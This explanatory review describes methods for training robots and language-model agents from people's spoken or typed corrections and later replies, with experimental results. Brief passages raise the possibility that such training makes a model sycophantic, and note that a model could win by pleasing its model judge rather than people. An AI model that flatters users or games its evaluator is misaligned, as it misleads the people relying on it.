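A trainer who tells a robot to move a little to the left wants it to move left now, and would prefer not to repeat the correction later. Researchers have tried two ways of making corrections last. They can turn the corrections into training data, so that the agent does the right thing unprompted in similar situations. They can also train the agent to respond better to corrections, so that it needs fewer of them, though an agent trained only in this way will still make the original mistake until someone corrects it.

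### Replaying a correction

A robot can seem to have learned from a correction when its policy hasn't changed. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) describes CorrectVLA, which adjusts the movements produced by a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The model's parameters stay fixed. After watching a failed attempt, a person writes one sentence, such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model converts the sentence into a direction, a rough size and a time window. On later attempts at the same task, the system adds a small downward push to the robot's movement during that window.

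The researchers tested this on a real robot arm after moving its base, which made it miss objects it could previously grasp. They wrote one sentence for each failing run of ten trials, which took them 40 to 80 seconds. Successes rose from 10 to 30 out of 30 in each of two conditions with familiar objects, and from 2 to 24 with a new object.

The arm kept succeeding after the person had stopped giving corrections, but "nothing is learned," as Kwon and colleagues put it. The system applies the stored push whether or not the robot needs it. When the researchers replayed a correction on all 50 attempts at a simulated task with a microwave, it fixed five of the nine failed attempts but made eight of the 41 successful ones fail. Unlike the features that FLEX adds, the stored push also doesn't include the reason for the correction, so a person has to give a new sentence for each new task.

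A push can also fix only one kind of mistake. In more than 70 percent of the failing tasks examined, the robot had the wrong target or lost track of the plan, so moving further down would not have helped. Folding a shirt and stacking boxes failed in all 30 trials, with or without a correction. The researchers wrote every correction themselves, so it is unclear how well other people would judge the size and timing of one. Those judgements seem to matter, because a language model that was shown the same simulated failures and wrote the same kind of correction fixed none of them.

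### Corrections as training data

*Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) divides control of a two-armed robot between two neural networks. Every four seconds, a high-level policy uses the camera images to choose a short instruction, such as "pick up the sponge". A low-level policy turns the instruction into movements. A trainer can interrupt by saying "stop" and then give a different instruction, such as "move to the left", which temporarily replaces the high-level policy's choice.

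When the trainer interrupts with an instruction, the robot obeys, and the system records the instruction and the camera images, starting two seconds before the interruption to allow for the trainer's reaction time. The researchers later retrain the high-level policy on these recordings and its original training data, keeping the low-level policy frozen. The high-level policy learns to choose the trainer's instruction by itself when the cameras show a similar scene.

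The researchers repeated this cycle two or three times for each of three tasks. The trainers had no background in computer science or robotics. The table shows the increase in success rate over the original robot, in percentage points. The ranges cover the different stages of each task.

| Task | While a trainer gave corrections | Working alone after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Packing three items into a bag | 25–50 | 20–45 |
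| Making a bag of trail mix | 30–45 | 15–20 |
| Cleaning a plate | 15–25 | 15–25 |

After retraining, the high-level policy began to issue its own corrections, such as "wiggle" when an object caught on the bag. For the bag task, the trainers provided only 2,028 recorded corrections, compared with 41,517 labelled segments in the original data. However, each success rate comes from only 20 trials, so a gain of 15 percentage points means three more successes. The researchers didn't test a robot that received extra training without the corrections.

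The original data took a lot of work to collect. For the bag task, people operated the robot by remote control 1,170 times while describing what they were doing, and they deliberately included ways of recovering from mistakes. Corrections could teach the robot when to wiggle only because it already knew how to do it. Shi and colleagues point out that the robot was far from perfect even with a trainer correcting it live, and they expect further progress to depend on better low-level skills.

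OLAF, a system described in *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), uses corrections to change the movements themselves. Suppose a robot arm should pick up some tomato sauce but heads to the right. The user presses a stop button and types that it should move to its left. GPT-4 receives the comment, the positions of the arm and the objects, and a list of simple moves, such as left, right, up or down, and picks the move that best fits the comment. Because people typically take a second or two to notice a mistake and react, the system edits the recording by adding this move to each action from just before the stop.

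The policy then trains on the edited recordings and on earlier demonstrations. It learns to link the leftward movement to what the camera showed at the time, so it shouldn't go left when the sauce is on the right. The trained policy controls the robot without GPT-4, which avoids a delay of one to five seconds per decision.

Liu and colleagues included a useful control, in which GPT-4 edited the recordings without seeing the user's comments. These are the average success rates over the four simulated tasks:

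| Training data added to the demonstrations | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The robot's attempts, unedited | 46.0% |
| Edited without the user's comments | 55.4% |
| Edited using short comments ("Move closer to the cup") | 57.4% |
| Edited using detailed comments that gave a direction | 63.8% |

More than half of the 17.8-point gain remained when GPT-4 didn't see the comments. Short comments added only two points, while detailed ones added more than eight. Even without comments, the user showed where the mistake was by pressing "stop". One computer science student with no robotics experience typed all the corrections, so the results don't show how much the benefit varies between people.

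On a real robot arm, OLAF raised success from 35 to 74 percent on one task and from 53 to 71 percent on another. In these tests, the user could also take control of the arm, and both OLAF and the comparison system learned from those takeovers. In simulation, adding OLAF to Sirius, a stronger method for learning from takeovers, raised average success only from 87.4 to 88.3 percent. Words may be most useful when the user can't easily show the robot what to do.

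### Imitation instead of reward

Yell At Your Robot and OLAF learn by *imitation*, not by reinforcement. They treat the correction as the right answer and make the policy more likely to give it in that situation. The update is the one Suhr and Artzi used in CerealBar, without the reward *r* or the factor *c*:

∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

Here *a* is the corrected action, which in Yell At Your Robot is the trainer's instruction. Imitation in effect gives a fixed reward of +1 to whatever the trainer recommended.

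This makes learning simpler and often safer, because it needs neither a reward formula nor risky trial and error. But an imitator can't learn from "that's wrong" alone, because the phrase doesn't specify an action to copy. An imitator also can't detect a mistaken correction. Maclin and Shavlik's agent could gradually unlearn bad advice when it led to low rewards, but OLAF will copy a correction that GPT-4 has misinterpreted just as it would a good one.

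Corrections solve a common problem with imitation. A robot that has seen only perfect demonstrations may not know what to do after it makes a mistake. DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") addresses this by letting the learner act, asking an expert what the learner should have done in the situations it reached, and adding the answers to the training data. Both systems follow this pattern, but the person corrects the robot in words instead of operating it.

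Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *CueLearner*, keep the reward and use corrections to guide what the agent tries. They use *relative feedback*, such as "more to the left", which gives the direction of an improvement but not its size. From a few hundred examples, they train a feedback model, φ, to predict how the trainer would correct an action *a* in a state *s*. The model can then correct the agent's plan several times before the agent moves:

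*a*ₖ₊₁ = *a*ₖ + φ(*s*, *a*ₖ)

Suppose a four-legged robot plans to walk 50 degrees too far to the right, and each correction can turn the plan by up to 20 degrees. The feedback model might turn the plan left by 20 degrees, then by another 20, then by about 10, and stop when the next correction it predicts is close to zero. The agent follows these corrected plans in every second episode, but it learns from the rewards in every episode. After a set number of episodes, the researchers switch the feedback model off.

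In a simulated navigation task, the robot received a reward only when it reached the goal or hit something, and ordinary reinforcement learning was ineffective. The robot learned to reach the goal with 350 to 500 pieces of relative feedback, but it needed almost ten times as many labels when they only marked actions as good or bad. In simulated billiards, the difference was about fivefold.

A program provided the feedback in most of these experiments. For the final test, the researchers gave 500 labels themselves in less than 40 minutes, choosing among "already optimal", "clockwise" and "counterclockwise". The resulting policy guided a real robot through obstacle courses with few collisions. Nobody spoke to the robot, but a system could easily turn "more to the left" into one of these three labels.

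The feedback model can also adjust a finished policy. When the researchers rotated the readings from the robot's distance sensor by 15 degrees, its success rate fell from 93 to 72 percent, and 500 labels raised it to 82 percent. The policy doesn't change, so the feedback model has to stay attached. This method resembles CorrectVLA's stored push, except that the correction depends on what the robot senses. The feedback model didn't help in a building very different from the training environment, where the robot needed much larger changes of direction.

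### Practising how to take corrections

An agent can also prepare for corrections before it meets the task they concern. In *Guiding Policies with Language via Meta-Learning*, Co-Reyes, Gupta and colleagues (2018) had a simulated agent find an object in a six-room building and take it to a coloured square in another room. The agent couldn't see through closed doors. After each failed attempt, a program used templates to produce a correction naming the first step the agent had missed, such as "enter the blue room".

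The agent practised on 1,700 versions of the task, for which the researchers had first trained expert policies using reinforcement learning and a programmed reward. On each version, the agent made an attempt, received a correction and tried again, with up to five corrections. For every state it reached, an expert policy supplied the best action, and the agent learned to imitate that action based on the original instruction, its earlier attempts and all the corrections so far. The instruction didn't say which rooms to visit, so the agent could predict the expert's actions much better if it learned what the corrections meant.

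The agent's parameters then stayed fixed while it attempted new tasks. On average, it completed 7 percent of a task's steps before any correction, 46 percent after one correction and 82 percent after five. Ordinary reinforcement learning took more than 1,000 attempts at a new task to reach a similar level, though it eventually did better. This comparison does not count the corrected agent's earlier practice.

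The agent did much worse when the corrections contained less information, and practice could not make up for what was missing. When the corrections gave only the direction of the next goal, such as "goal room is southwest", the agent completed 56 percent of the steps after five corrections. When they gave only yes-or-no information, such as "you are in the wrong room", it completed 9 percent.

The agent also needed access to its earlier corrections. A version that received only the latest one completed 63 percent of the steps after five corrections, and tended to undo its earlier progress. The agent had permanently learned how to use corrections, but receiving them did not change its parameters. If someone erased all the corrections and set the same task again, it would perform as it did before receiving them.

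In 2021, Watkins, Darrell and colleagues, in *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation*, added a step that makes the task itself stick. Their method has three phases:

- **Grounding.** The agent learns to follow advice on simple tasks, using reinforcement learning with a reward for doing what the advice recommends. It starts with easy advice, such as which way to go next. It then uses recordings of itself following this advice to learn harder kinds, such as a point to aim for or "Open the blue door".
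- **Improvement.** A trainer guides the agent through a new task. The system removes the advice from the recordings and trains a second policy to imitate the actions.
- **Evaluation.** The second policy does the task with no advice.

The advised policy, *q*(*a* | *s*, τ, *c*), gives the probability of action *a* in state *s*, given the task τ and the advice *c*. The second policy, π(*a* | *s*, τ), does not receive the advice. If the trainer said "left" at a junction, the second policy can reproduce the turn only by linking it to the junction and the goal.

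Watkins and colleagues measured how much feedback each method needed by counting each piece of advice, each demonstrated action and each reward as one unit. Across four maze tasks, their method needed less than a twentieth as many units as reinforcement learning and about an eighth as many as demonstrations, even including the grounding phase. But the units don't all take the same effort, because a person may take longer to choose a good point to aim for than to judge a single move.

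Programs gave most of the advice. In a small test with people, researchers from the same university gave advice by clicking on a screen. After 30 minutes, a simulated four-legged robot did about as well as one that had learned from 3,000 more units of programmed reward, but there were only two runs per condition. When the agent interpreted the advice poorly, the final policy stopped improving before it had fully learned the task. Reinforcement learning could eventually overtake that policy, but it needed much more supervision.

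### Learning from conversations with people

Liang, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control*, collected corrections from 35 people who were neither engineers nor researchers. These users taught simulated robots to do tasks by typing messages to PaLM 2, a language model. PaLM 2 answered each message with a short program that defined a reward, and a separate controller found movements that earned a high reward. The user watched the robot and typed a correction if necessary. After at most seven rounds, the user marked the session as a success or a failure.

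PaLM 2 could use a correction for the rest of the conversation, but its parameters didn't change. The researchers therefore retrained it on 299 successful sessions, along with reworded versions of the users' messages. The model learned to predict how a session would continue, including what the user would say next. After each message from the user, it generated eight possible continuations, chose the one that reached success in the fewest turns, and sent only the first program from that continuation to the robot. Engineers call this kind of planning *model predictive control*.

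The researchers compared this version with three others on tasks that were not in the training data. The users didn't know which version they were talking to.

| Version | Success on the first attempt | Success including corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Original PaLM 2 | 17.5% | 39.4% |
| Original PaLM 2, shown similar past sessions | 27.9% | 51.9% |
| Trained to give the final program immediately | 41.7% | 59.4% |
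| Trained to predict the whole conversation | 34.8% | 66.3% |

The first attempt comes before any correction, so it shows what the model can do from an instruction alone. Predicting whole conversations doubled the success rate on first attempts, but training the model to give the final program immediately raised it further. Predicting conversations had the advantage once users started to correct the robot. Successful sessions also became shorter, averaging 1.9 messages instead of 2.4.

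While training the model, the researchers added the label "top-user" to sessions from the ten users who were best at teaching the robots. Afterwards, they had the model respond as if every user were one of these ten. In a test with two of the five robots, removing the label lowered success on new tasks by 10.5 percentage points. Training only on the top users' sessions lowered it even more, so the other users' sessions were useful too.

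The method also raised average success on two real robots, from 53.8 to 75 percent across eight tasks. However, people tried each task only four or five times, and they needed as many messages as before.

### Training with a critic that knows the answer

*Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook et al., 2026) trains a language model by reinforcement learning to use comments within a conversation. The comments come from a critic, which can be a copy of the same model that is also given the correct answer. The critic doesn't have to be more capable than the model it comments on, because knowing the answer makes mistakes easier to find.

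The agent attempts a maths problem, and a program checks its answer. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and ends the conversation. After a wrong answer, the critic gives a hint without revealing the solution, and the agent tries again. If it runs out of turns, it receives no reward. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the agent's parameters to make successful conversations more likely.

After this training, Gemini 2.5 Flash did almost as well with a critic's help as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of hard maths problems. It also got better at using comments on other subjects, and its average score on abstract puzzles, programming and linguistics problems rose from 31.9 to 38.9 percent. Reinforcement learning on maths problems without comments left this average unchanged. In one example, the original model received precise corrections but repeated its wrong answer, whereas the trained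 model changed its approach and solved the problem.

Some of the benefit remained without a critic. On ten other multi-turn tasks, including Wordle, poker and maze navigation, the average score rose from 46.9 to 51.7 percent, though code editing got slightly worse. In another experiment, the researchers also trained the agent to predict the critic's comments without seeing the correct answer. The agent could then criticise its own attempts, and it did better with its own criticism than with comments from the critic, which knew the answer.

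No people gave comments in these experiments. The critic was almost always well informed, and the researchers detected it revealing the solution in only 0.3 percent of cases. A real user may write two vague words or be wrong. An agent that has learned to trust comments could do worse in those cases than one that ignores them. Klissarov and colleagues also raise the possibility that such training encourages sycophancy.

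### What each method needs and what it leaves behind

| Method | Needed before the corrections | Source of the corrections | What remains without a trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectVLA | A policy that almost succeeds | The researchers, in writing | A stored push for one task |
| Yell At Your Robot | A robot with many low-level skills | People, by voice | Better choices between those skills |
| OLAF | Demonstrations and known object positions | One student, by typing | Better movements in similar situations |
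| CueLearner | A programmed reward and a simulator | Mostly programs | A policy learned from reward |
| Meta-learning | Many practice tasks with expert policies | Templates | The ability to use corrections |
| Advice distillation | Practice at following advice | Mostly programs | A policy for the new task |
| Language model predictive control | A model that can write robot programs | People, by typing | Better first attempts and responses |
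| Reinforcement learning with language feedback | Problems with answers a program can check | A model that sees the answer | Better use of comments and some self-correction |

Turning corrections into training data makes sense when a robot keeps making the same few mistakes, because the trainer's effort goes directly into fixing them. A different mistake, however, needs new corrections and more training. Training an agent to follow corrections takes more work at the start, which is easier to justify if the agent will face many different tasks. In the maze experiments, Watkins and colleagues found that four new tasks were enough to make the grounding phase worthwhile, but they expected that harder environments would require many more.

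An agent could use a correction during the task and then train on the result with the correction removed, as in advice distillation. Klissarov and colleagues improved only the use of comments within a conversation, and say that making those gains permanent is still an open problem. One attempt to do so, self-distillation from user replies, trains a language model towards the answer it would have given if it had already seen the user's reply.

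## How are language-model agents trained on what users say back?

People who chat with a language model often correct it without thinking of themselves as trainers. If it writes a sentence when they wanted one word, they type "I said YES or NO only". That message is feedback on the last reply, and developers can use it to change how the model replies in future.

A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, each token is an action. The state is the conversation so far, including the tokens the model has already written, and the policy is the probability the model gives to each possible next token. An agent that uses tools also writes its commands as tokens, so a complaint such as "you should have checked the file first" can change which tool it uses.

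Feedback from users is simpler to process for a language-model agent than for a robot. There is no speech to transcribe, and the agent waits for the user after each reply, so the system knows which reply the message follows. Credit assignment is still a problem within the reply, which may contain hundreds of tokens when only a few of them caused the complaint.

Many messages contain no feedback. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort users' messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27 percent of messages opened a conversation and 40 percent made a new request. In another 27 percent, users asked again with some feedback, such as a clarification or complaint, and in 5 percent they repeated the request without any. Only 1.25 percent expressed praise or satisfaction, so a system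 that learned only from praise would have very little to learn from. Feedback was much more common later in long conversations, where users asked again with feedback in 83 percent of messages after the fifth turn.

### Training on a rewritten reply

One way to use comments is *imitation learning from language feedback*, which researchers developed between 2022 and 2024, mainly for summaries and computer programs. A person comments on an output, a model writes several revisions, and a second model or a set of program tests picks the best. The original model then trains on that revision without seeing the comment, so that it learns to produce similar output on its first attempt. For summaries, this worked better than training on human-written ones, but a single round did worse than generating 64 summaries and having a reward model choose the best. For programs, people's comments covered more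 bugs than a language model's, some of which were as unhelpful as "Great job!" People commented on stored outputs, and each new round needed new comments.

Jin and colleagues took feedback that users had already given in WildChat conversations and had Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, use it to revise the replies. Training then made each revision more likely relative to the original reply. The model also received a short summary of the user's preferences, which a language model had written from that user's earlier conversations.

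For requests without feedback, the model instead wrote 64 replies, a reward model scored them against the summary of the user's preferences, and the best and worst replies formed the pair. This way, the model could learn from what a user said in other conversations.

Another language model compared Llama's replies with ChatGPT's original ones on conversations from 100 users. Llama won 32.5 percent of these comparisons before training and 52.0 percent after training on the revisions. In a control experiment, Llama wrote the new replies without seeing the user's feedback or its own first attempt, and it still won 46.3 percent after training on them. So roughly 14 of the 19.5 points gained didn't depend on the user's feedback. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of how well a model answers requests, the two versions scored almost the same, 35.2 percent for the revisions and 34.7 percent for the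 control.

The researchers used reward models to discard revisions that were worse than the original and to remove other poor examples. Without this filtering, the gain on the users' conversations fell from about 23 points to 2.5. The users' feedback helped, but the filtering seems to have mattered at least as much.

Another reason to be careful with these results is that a user's complaint may not always fit the reply that Llama revised. To avoid training on ChatGPT's writing, Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones from Llama, so each complaint was originally about a different reply.

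Ten people also compared 50 pairs of replies each, to evaluate the models rather than train them. They preferred the model trained on revisions to the untrained one 72.6 percent of the time, and the model trained with the second method 74.0 percent of the time. The researchers also trained a model on maths conversations in which simulated users pointed to a wrong step without correcting it. Its average accuracy on four sets of reasoning problems rose from 26.5 to 31.8 percent.

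### Scoring each token in hindsight

A rewritten reply can contain many changes the user didn't ask for. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* with a method called self-distillation policy optimisation, which leaves the reply as it is and works out which of its tokens look worse once the user has responded.

Suppose someone asks, "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." The system adds the complaint to the original request, labelled as a future message that should guide the answer. The same model with this extra text is called the *hindsight model*. It calculates how likely each token of the old reply is given the complaint, without writing a new reply.

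The advantage of token *i* is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

A*ᵢ* = log π(*yᵢ* | *x*, *o*, *y*₍<*ᵢ*₎) − log π(*yᵢ* | *x*, *y*₍<*ᵢ*₎)

*x* is the conversation up to the reply, *yᵢ* is the token, *y*₍<*ᵢ*₎ are the tokens before it in the reply, and *o* is the user's later message. The logarithm is natural.

Suppose that, after writing "YES", the model could only stop or add a comma and continue. It originally gave the comma a probability of 0.40, but in hindsight this falls to 0.10.

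| Next token | Probability before the complaint | Probability in hindsight | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 0.40 | 0.10 | ln 0.25 ≈ −1.39 |
| End of reply | 0.60 | 0.90 | ln 1.5 ≈ +0.41 |

The model wrote the comma, so training uses the −1.39. It changes the policy in the direction

A*ᵢ* · ∇ log π(*yᵢ* | *x*, *y*₍<*ᵢ*₎)

which makes the comma less likely the next time the model is in this position. This is the rule that COACH uses for a trainer's button presses, except that each token now has its own number. The complaint doesn't have to lower the probability of "YES", which was a perfectly good answer.

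The name comes from *distillation*, which means training one model, the student, to give the same probabilities as another, the teacher. Here the student and teacher are the same model, but only the teacher has seen the user's message. A common measure of how far the student is from the teacher is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ π(*v*) [log π(*v*) − log π_h(*v*)]

The sum runs over every possible next token *v*, and π_h is the hindsight model's probability. The bracketed term is the negative of the advantage, so the divergence is the negative of the average advantage. In the example, the divergence is 0.40 × 1.39 − 0.60 × 0.41, or about 0.31.

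To reduce the divergence, training follows its gradient. If the hindsight model stays fixed during the update, the gradient is

∇KL = −Σ π(*v*) A(*v*) ∇ log π(*v*)

The remaining term of the derivative, Σ π(*v*) ∇ log π(*v*), is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. A step that reduces the divergence therefore makes the same change, on average, as the advantage rule. If the hindsight probability of the comma stayed at 0.10, its advantage would shrink to −0.69 when the model's own probability fell to 0.20, and to zero when that probability reached 0.10.

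Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that, under idealised assumptions about how users respond and how the model uses their messages, this procedure increases a hidden reward that represents what the user wants. In practice, the assumption about the model means that it has to understand the complaint. The model learns nothing from a message that doesn't change its predictions, and it learns the wrong thing if it misunderstands the message.

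The researchers calculated the advantages for 24 example conversations. When a user asked for an email to be made more formal, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" received large negative advantages. When the user followed a request for an email with an unrelated arithmetic problem, the advantages were close to zero throughout. A change of subject sometimes produced a slightly positive signal, as if the user had mildly approved of the response.

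### Results from logs and simulated users

Kleine Buening and colleagues first trained four small models on 14,000 logged conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat selected for some sign of user feedback. The table shows three of the tests they used. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model, IFEval measures how often the model follows precise instructions, and Arena-Hard here covers difficult maths and coding requests. All scores are percentages.

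| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Olmo3-7B, first version | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 |
| Olmo3-7B, later version | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |

Qwen3-8B improved on every test, including ones for creative writing and general knowledge, but most of its gains were small. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved the most on AlpacaEval but got worse at maths and coding. The researchers suggest that weaker models get a less reliable signal because they are worse at using the user's message.

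Selecting the conversations also helped. When trained on the same number of conversations chosen at random from WildChat, Qwen3-8B gained only 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and lost 0.6 on Arena-Hard. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B only to imitate the logged replies, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9, so the improvement must have come from the users' messages and not from copying ChatGPT.

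Older OpenAI models wrote the replies in the logs, and the logs don't include the probabilities those models gave to their tokens. The researchers therefore couldn't correct for the difference between the old policy and the new one the way Suhr and Artzi did in CerealBar with their factor *c*.

In the second set of experiments, Qwen3-4B wrote its own replies and learned from each of the user's responses. Qwen3-8B played the user, who liked short, casual summaries that a beginner could understand. After 50 interactions, the trained model beat the untrained one in over 85 percent of comparisons, and after 200, in over 95 percent. It did at least as well as a model with a full description of the user's preferences in its prompt.

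The researchers then reversed the simulated user's preferences after 250 interactions, for example from short and casual to detailed and professional. The model soon unlearned the old style and adopted the new one. In another experiment, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences one after another, with 500 interactions for each, and kept the earlier ones.

These win rates show that a model can learn quickly from a consistent user with a clear preference, but not how quickly it would learn from a person. Qwen3-8B also judged the comparisons in the summary experiment, so the model could score well by learning to write summaries that Qwen3-8B would pick, even if a person would not.

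Another team got weaker results with the method. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained two models on conversations with simulated users and tested them on new requests. Self-distillation on the users' full messages raised the average score of Qwen3-8B from 49.2 to 49.6 but lowered that of the larger Ministral3-14B from 49.8 to 48.7. The team was comparing this method with one of its own, which it may have tuned more carefully. Still, the results suggest that the gains depend on the model and the data, and that a bigger model doesn't guarantee them.

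Self-distillation can also make a model worse. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) reports that a model with 9 billion parameters scored lower on several tests than it had before self-distillation when the training included no signal of whether the task had succeeded. Its score fell by 5.5 percentage points on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from different sources. The experiment involved agents that use tools, not conversations with users, but a user's message doesn't always reveal whether a task succeeded either.

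### What to show the hindsight model

A user's message can contain several kinds of information, and the hindsight model uses all of it. For example, a user might point out a wrong date, ask for a kitchen analogy, and then request a poem about something else. The correct date belongs in any answer to the original question, but the analogy suits this user at this moment, and the poem has nothing to do with the first reply. A model trained on the whole message may start offering kitchen analogies to people who don't want them.

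Li and colleagues have a language model divide a user's message into three parts by how widely each should apply, whereas ECLAIR splits a remark by what it says about the robot's actions. The model labels a part "Fix" if every correct answer to the original request would have to satisfy it, "Spec" if it is a compatible but optional refinement, and "Null" if it gives no reliable direction for improving the answer.

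The system uses only the Fix parts for self-distillation, which changes the model's default replies. It uses the Spec parts to train a second component, the specialist, which reads a new request and the model's answer and either leaves the answer alone or suggests a change. In every test, the specialist's suggestions changed fewer than 20 percent of the answers. The table gives the average scores on new requests from the experiment described above.

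| Training | Qwen3-8B | Ministral3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 49.8 |
| Self-distillation on whole messages | 49.6 | 48.7 |
| Self-distillation on Fix parts only | 51.9 | 51.4 |
| Fix parts plus the specialist | 55.9 | 53.2 |

Training Ministral3-14B's default replies on both the Fix and Spec parts gave a score of 51.1, slightly lower than training on the Fix parts alone. This supports the researchers' claim that optional preferences shouldn't become general habits. Only about a fifth of the pieces of feedback they extracted counted as Fix, so most were unsuitable for changing the default.

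The form of the feedback also matters. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on 282 maths problems in three ways. The first version received only a score for each final answer. The second used a hindsight model that was given a complete reference solution, and the third used one that was given a critique of the model's own attempt. A larger language model wrote each critique by copying the attempt's correct steps word for word and changing the wrong ones as little as possible.

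On average, the version with scores solved 19.7 percent of the test problems, the version with reference solutions 30.6 percent, and the version with critiques 35.8 percent. The token advantages help explain the difference. A reference solution may use a different method or notation from the student's, so the hindsight model gives a lower probability to almost everything the student wrote, including correct steps. When a critique follows the student's steps, the negative advantages fall mostly where the reasoning goes wrong.

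When the critique praised a step with only "This step is correct", without repeating the step, the hindsight model tended to lower the probability of the student's correct working, the opposite of the intended effect. With no copy of the step to follow, the model shifted towards its own wording.

The study used only 30 test problems, so each one accounts for more than 3 percentage points. For each measure, the researchers reported the best result from any stage of training. The critic had access to the correct solution, and no users took part. Still, the mechanism should apply to people's messages too. A user who pastes in a complete alternative answer may teach the model less precisely than one who points to the faulty sentence.

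### Training while people use the agent

In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use both scores and corrections to train a personal agent during normal use. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that can carry out tasks on a person's computer. The agent's language model runs on a server, and each new message from the user arrives there with the next request. The system treats that message as a response to the agent's previous reply.

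One server generates the replies, another evaluates them, and a third trains the model, so training doesn't interrupt the conversation. The system starts an update after every 16 training examples and moves the new parameters to the reply server when they are ready. The researchers used eight graphics processors for this personal agent, which is more hardware than an ordinary laptop has.

The judge is also a language model. It reads the agent's reply and the user's next message, then votes +1 if the reply was good, −1 if it was bad or 0 if that is unclear. If it votes more than once, the majority vote becomes the score. It also checks whether the message contains a useful correction and, if so, rewrites the correction as a short hint. "Thanks, looks good" produces a score but no hint, while "you should have checked the file first" can produce both.

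The score applies to the reply as a whole, so a −1 for "YES, water is wet" lowers the probability of "YES" along with everything after it. The hint works like the complaint in the previous example. The system shows it to a copy of the model and compares the token probabilities with and without it. This can separate the good parts of the reply from the bad ones, but it is possible only when the user has offered a correction. The training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is the sum of the two:

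L = *w*₁L_score + *w*₂L_hint

The researchers set both weights to 1.

A vague or irrelevant hint may change the model's predictions drastically, which can make training unstable. The system therefore writes three candidate hints. For each hint, it finds the model's four most likely tokens at every position in the reply, both with and without the hint. It then picks the hint for which these lists overlap most.

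This procedure favours hints that fit the model's existing reply but doesn't check whether they are true. Bad hints may be common. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) found that roughly a third of the hints a model wrote about its own attempts were wrong or empty. OpenClaw-RL's judge has the user's message to work from, which should help, but the quality of its hints still depends on the quality of the message and how well the judge interprets it.

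The second safeguard is *clipping*, which limits the difference between the two log-probabilities to between −1 and 1. The comma's advantage of −1.39 would become −1. In a test on tool-use tasks, training without clipping left half of the model's replies so long that they were cut off, compared with a fifth with clipping.

The system also learns from the alternatives to the token the model chose. In the water example, it would lower the probability of the comma and also raise the probability of stopping. When the researchers used only the tokens in the reply, the agent needed about three times as many sessions to learn its users' preferences.

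### How many sessions it takes

Wang and colleagues tested the system on three simulated users, all played by the language model Qwen3-32B. The student wanted homework answers that didn't look as if an AI had written them, without bold text or numbered lists. The teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and the teacher wanted friendly comments with phrases such as "well done!" Each session was one task, and the user's first message didn't mention the preference. The researchers counted how many sessions passed before the agent's first reply satisfied the user in three sessions in a row.

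They trained one agent on all three users together and a separate agent for each user. They also tested two memory systems, Mem0 and Cognee, which store information from earlier sessions and add it to later prompts without changing the model. The table shows the average number of sessions, so lower is better.

| Method | All users together | Each user separately |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
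| Scores alone | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints alone | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Combining hints and scores worked better than using either alone. Hints carry more information than scores, but many messages don't contain one, so an agent that relies on hints alone has fewer chances to learn. The quality of the hints also matters. In a test with a larger model, choosing hints at random raised the average from 12.5 sessions to 16.1, slightly worse than the 15.8 for scores alone.

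The advantage over memory depended on training the users together. With separate agents, the full method and the memory systems needed nearly the same number of sessions, 15.0 and 15.1. For the student, memory was clearly better, with Mem0 needing 13.4 sessions and the full method 19.2. Training still has the advantage of not making later prompts longer.

Joint training might help because an agent with three users collects examples faster and because, as Wang and colleagues suggest, the three users' preferences are related. The student's homework went to the teaching assistant and then the teacher, so their tasks had a lot in common. Joint training might be slower for users with unrelated or conflicting preferences.

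All three preferences were also simple and constant. A program can check whether a reply contains bold text or at least 100 tokens, but a person may want more detail one day and less the next. The ten-session result, averaged over five runs, therefore applies to cooperative simulated users and does not estimate how long a real person would have to train the agent.

### Simulated users and real ones

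Most of these experiments used logs or simulations. The table shows who or what provided the feedback used for training.

| Experiment | Source of the feedback | Test of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, general conversations | Logs of real users | Language-model judges and ten people |
| Jin and colleagues, maths | Simulated users | Reasoning problems |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues, general replies | Logs of real users | Standard tests |
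| Kleine Buening and colleagues, personal preferences | Simulated users | Language-model judges |
| Li and colleagues | Simulated users in one test, logs in another | Standard tests and a reward model |
| Kara and Ersoy | A language model that had the solution | 30 maths problems |
| Wang and colleagues, personal agent | Simulated users | Whether the first reply fitted the preference |

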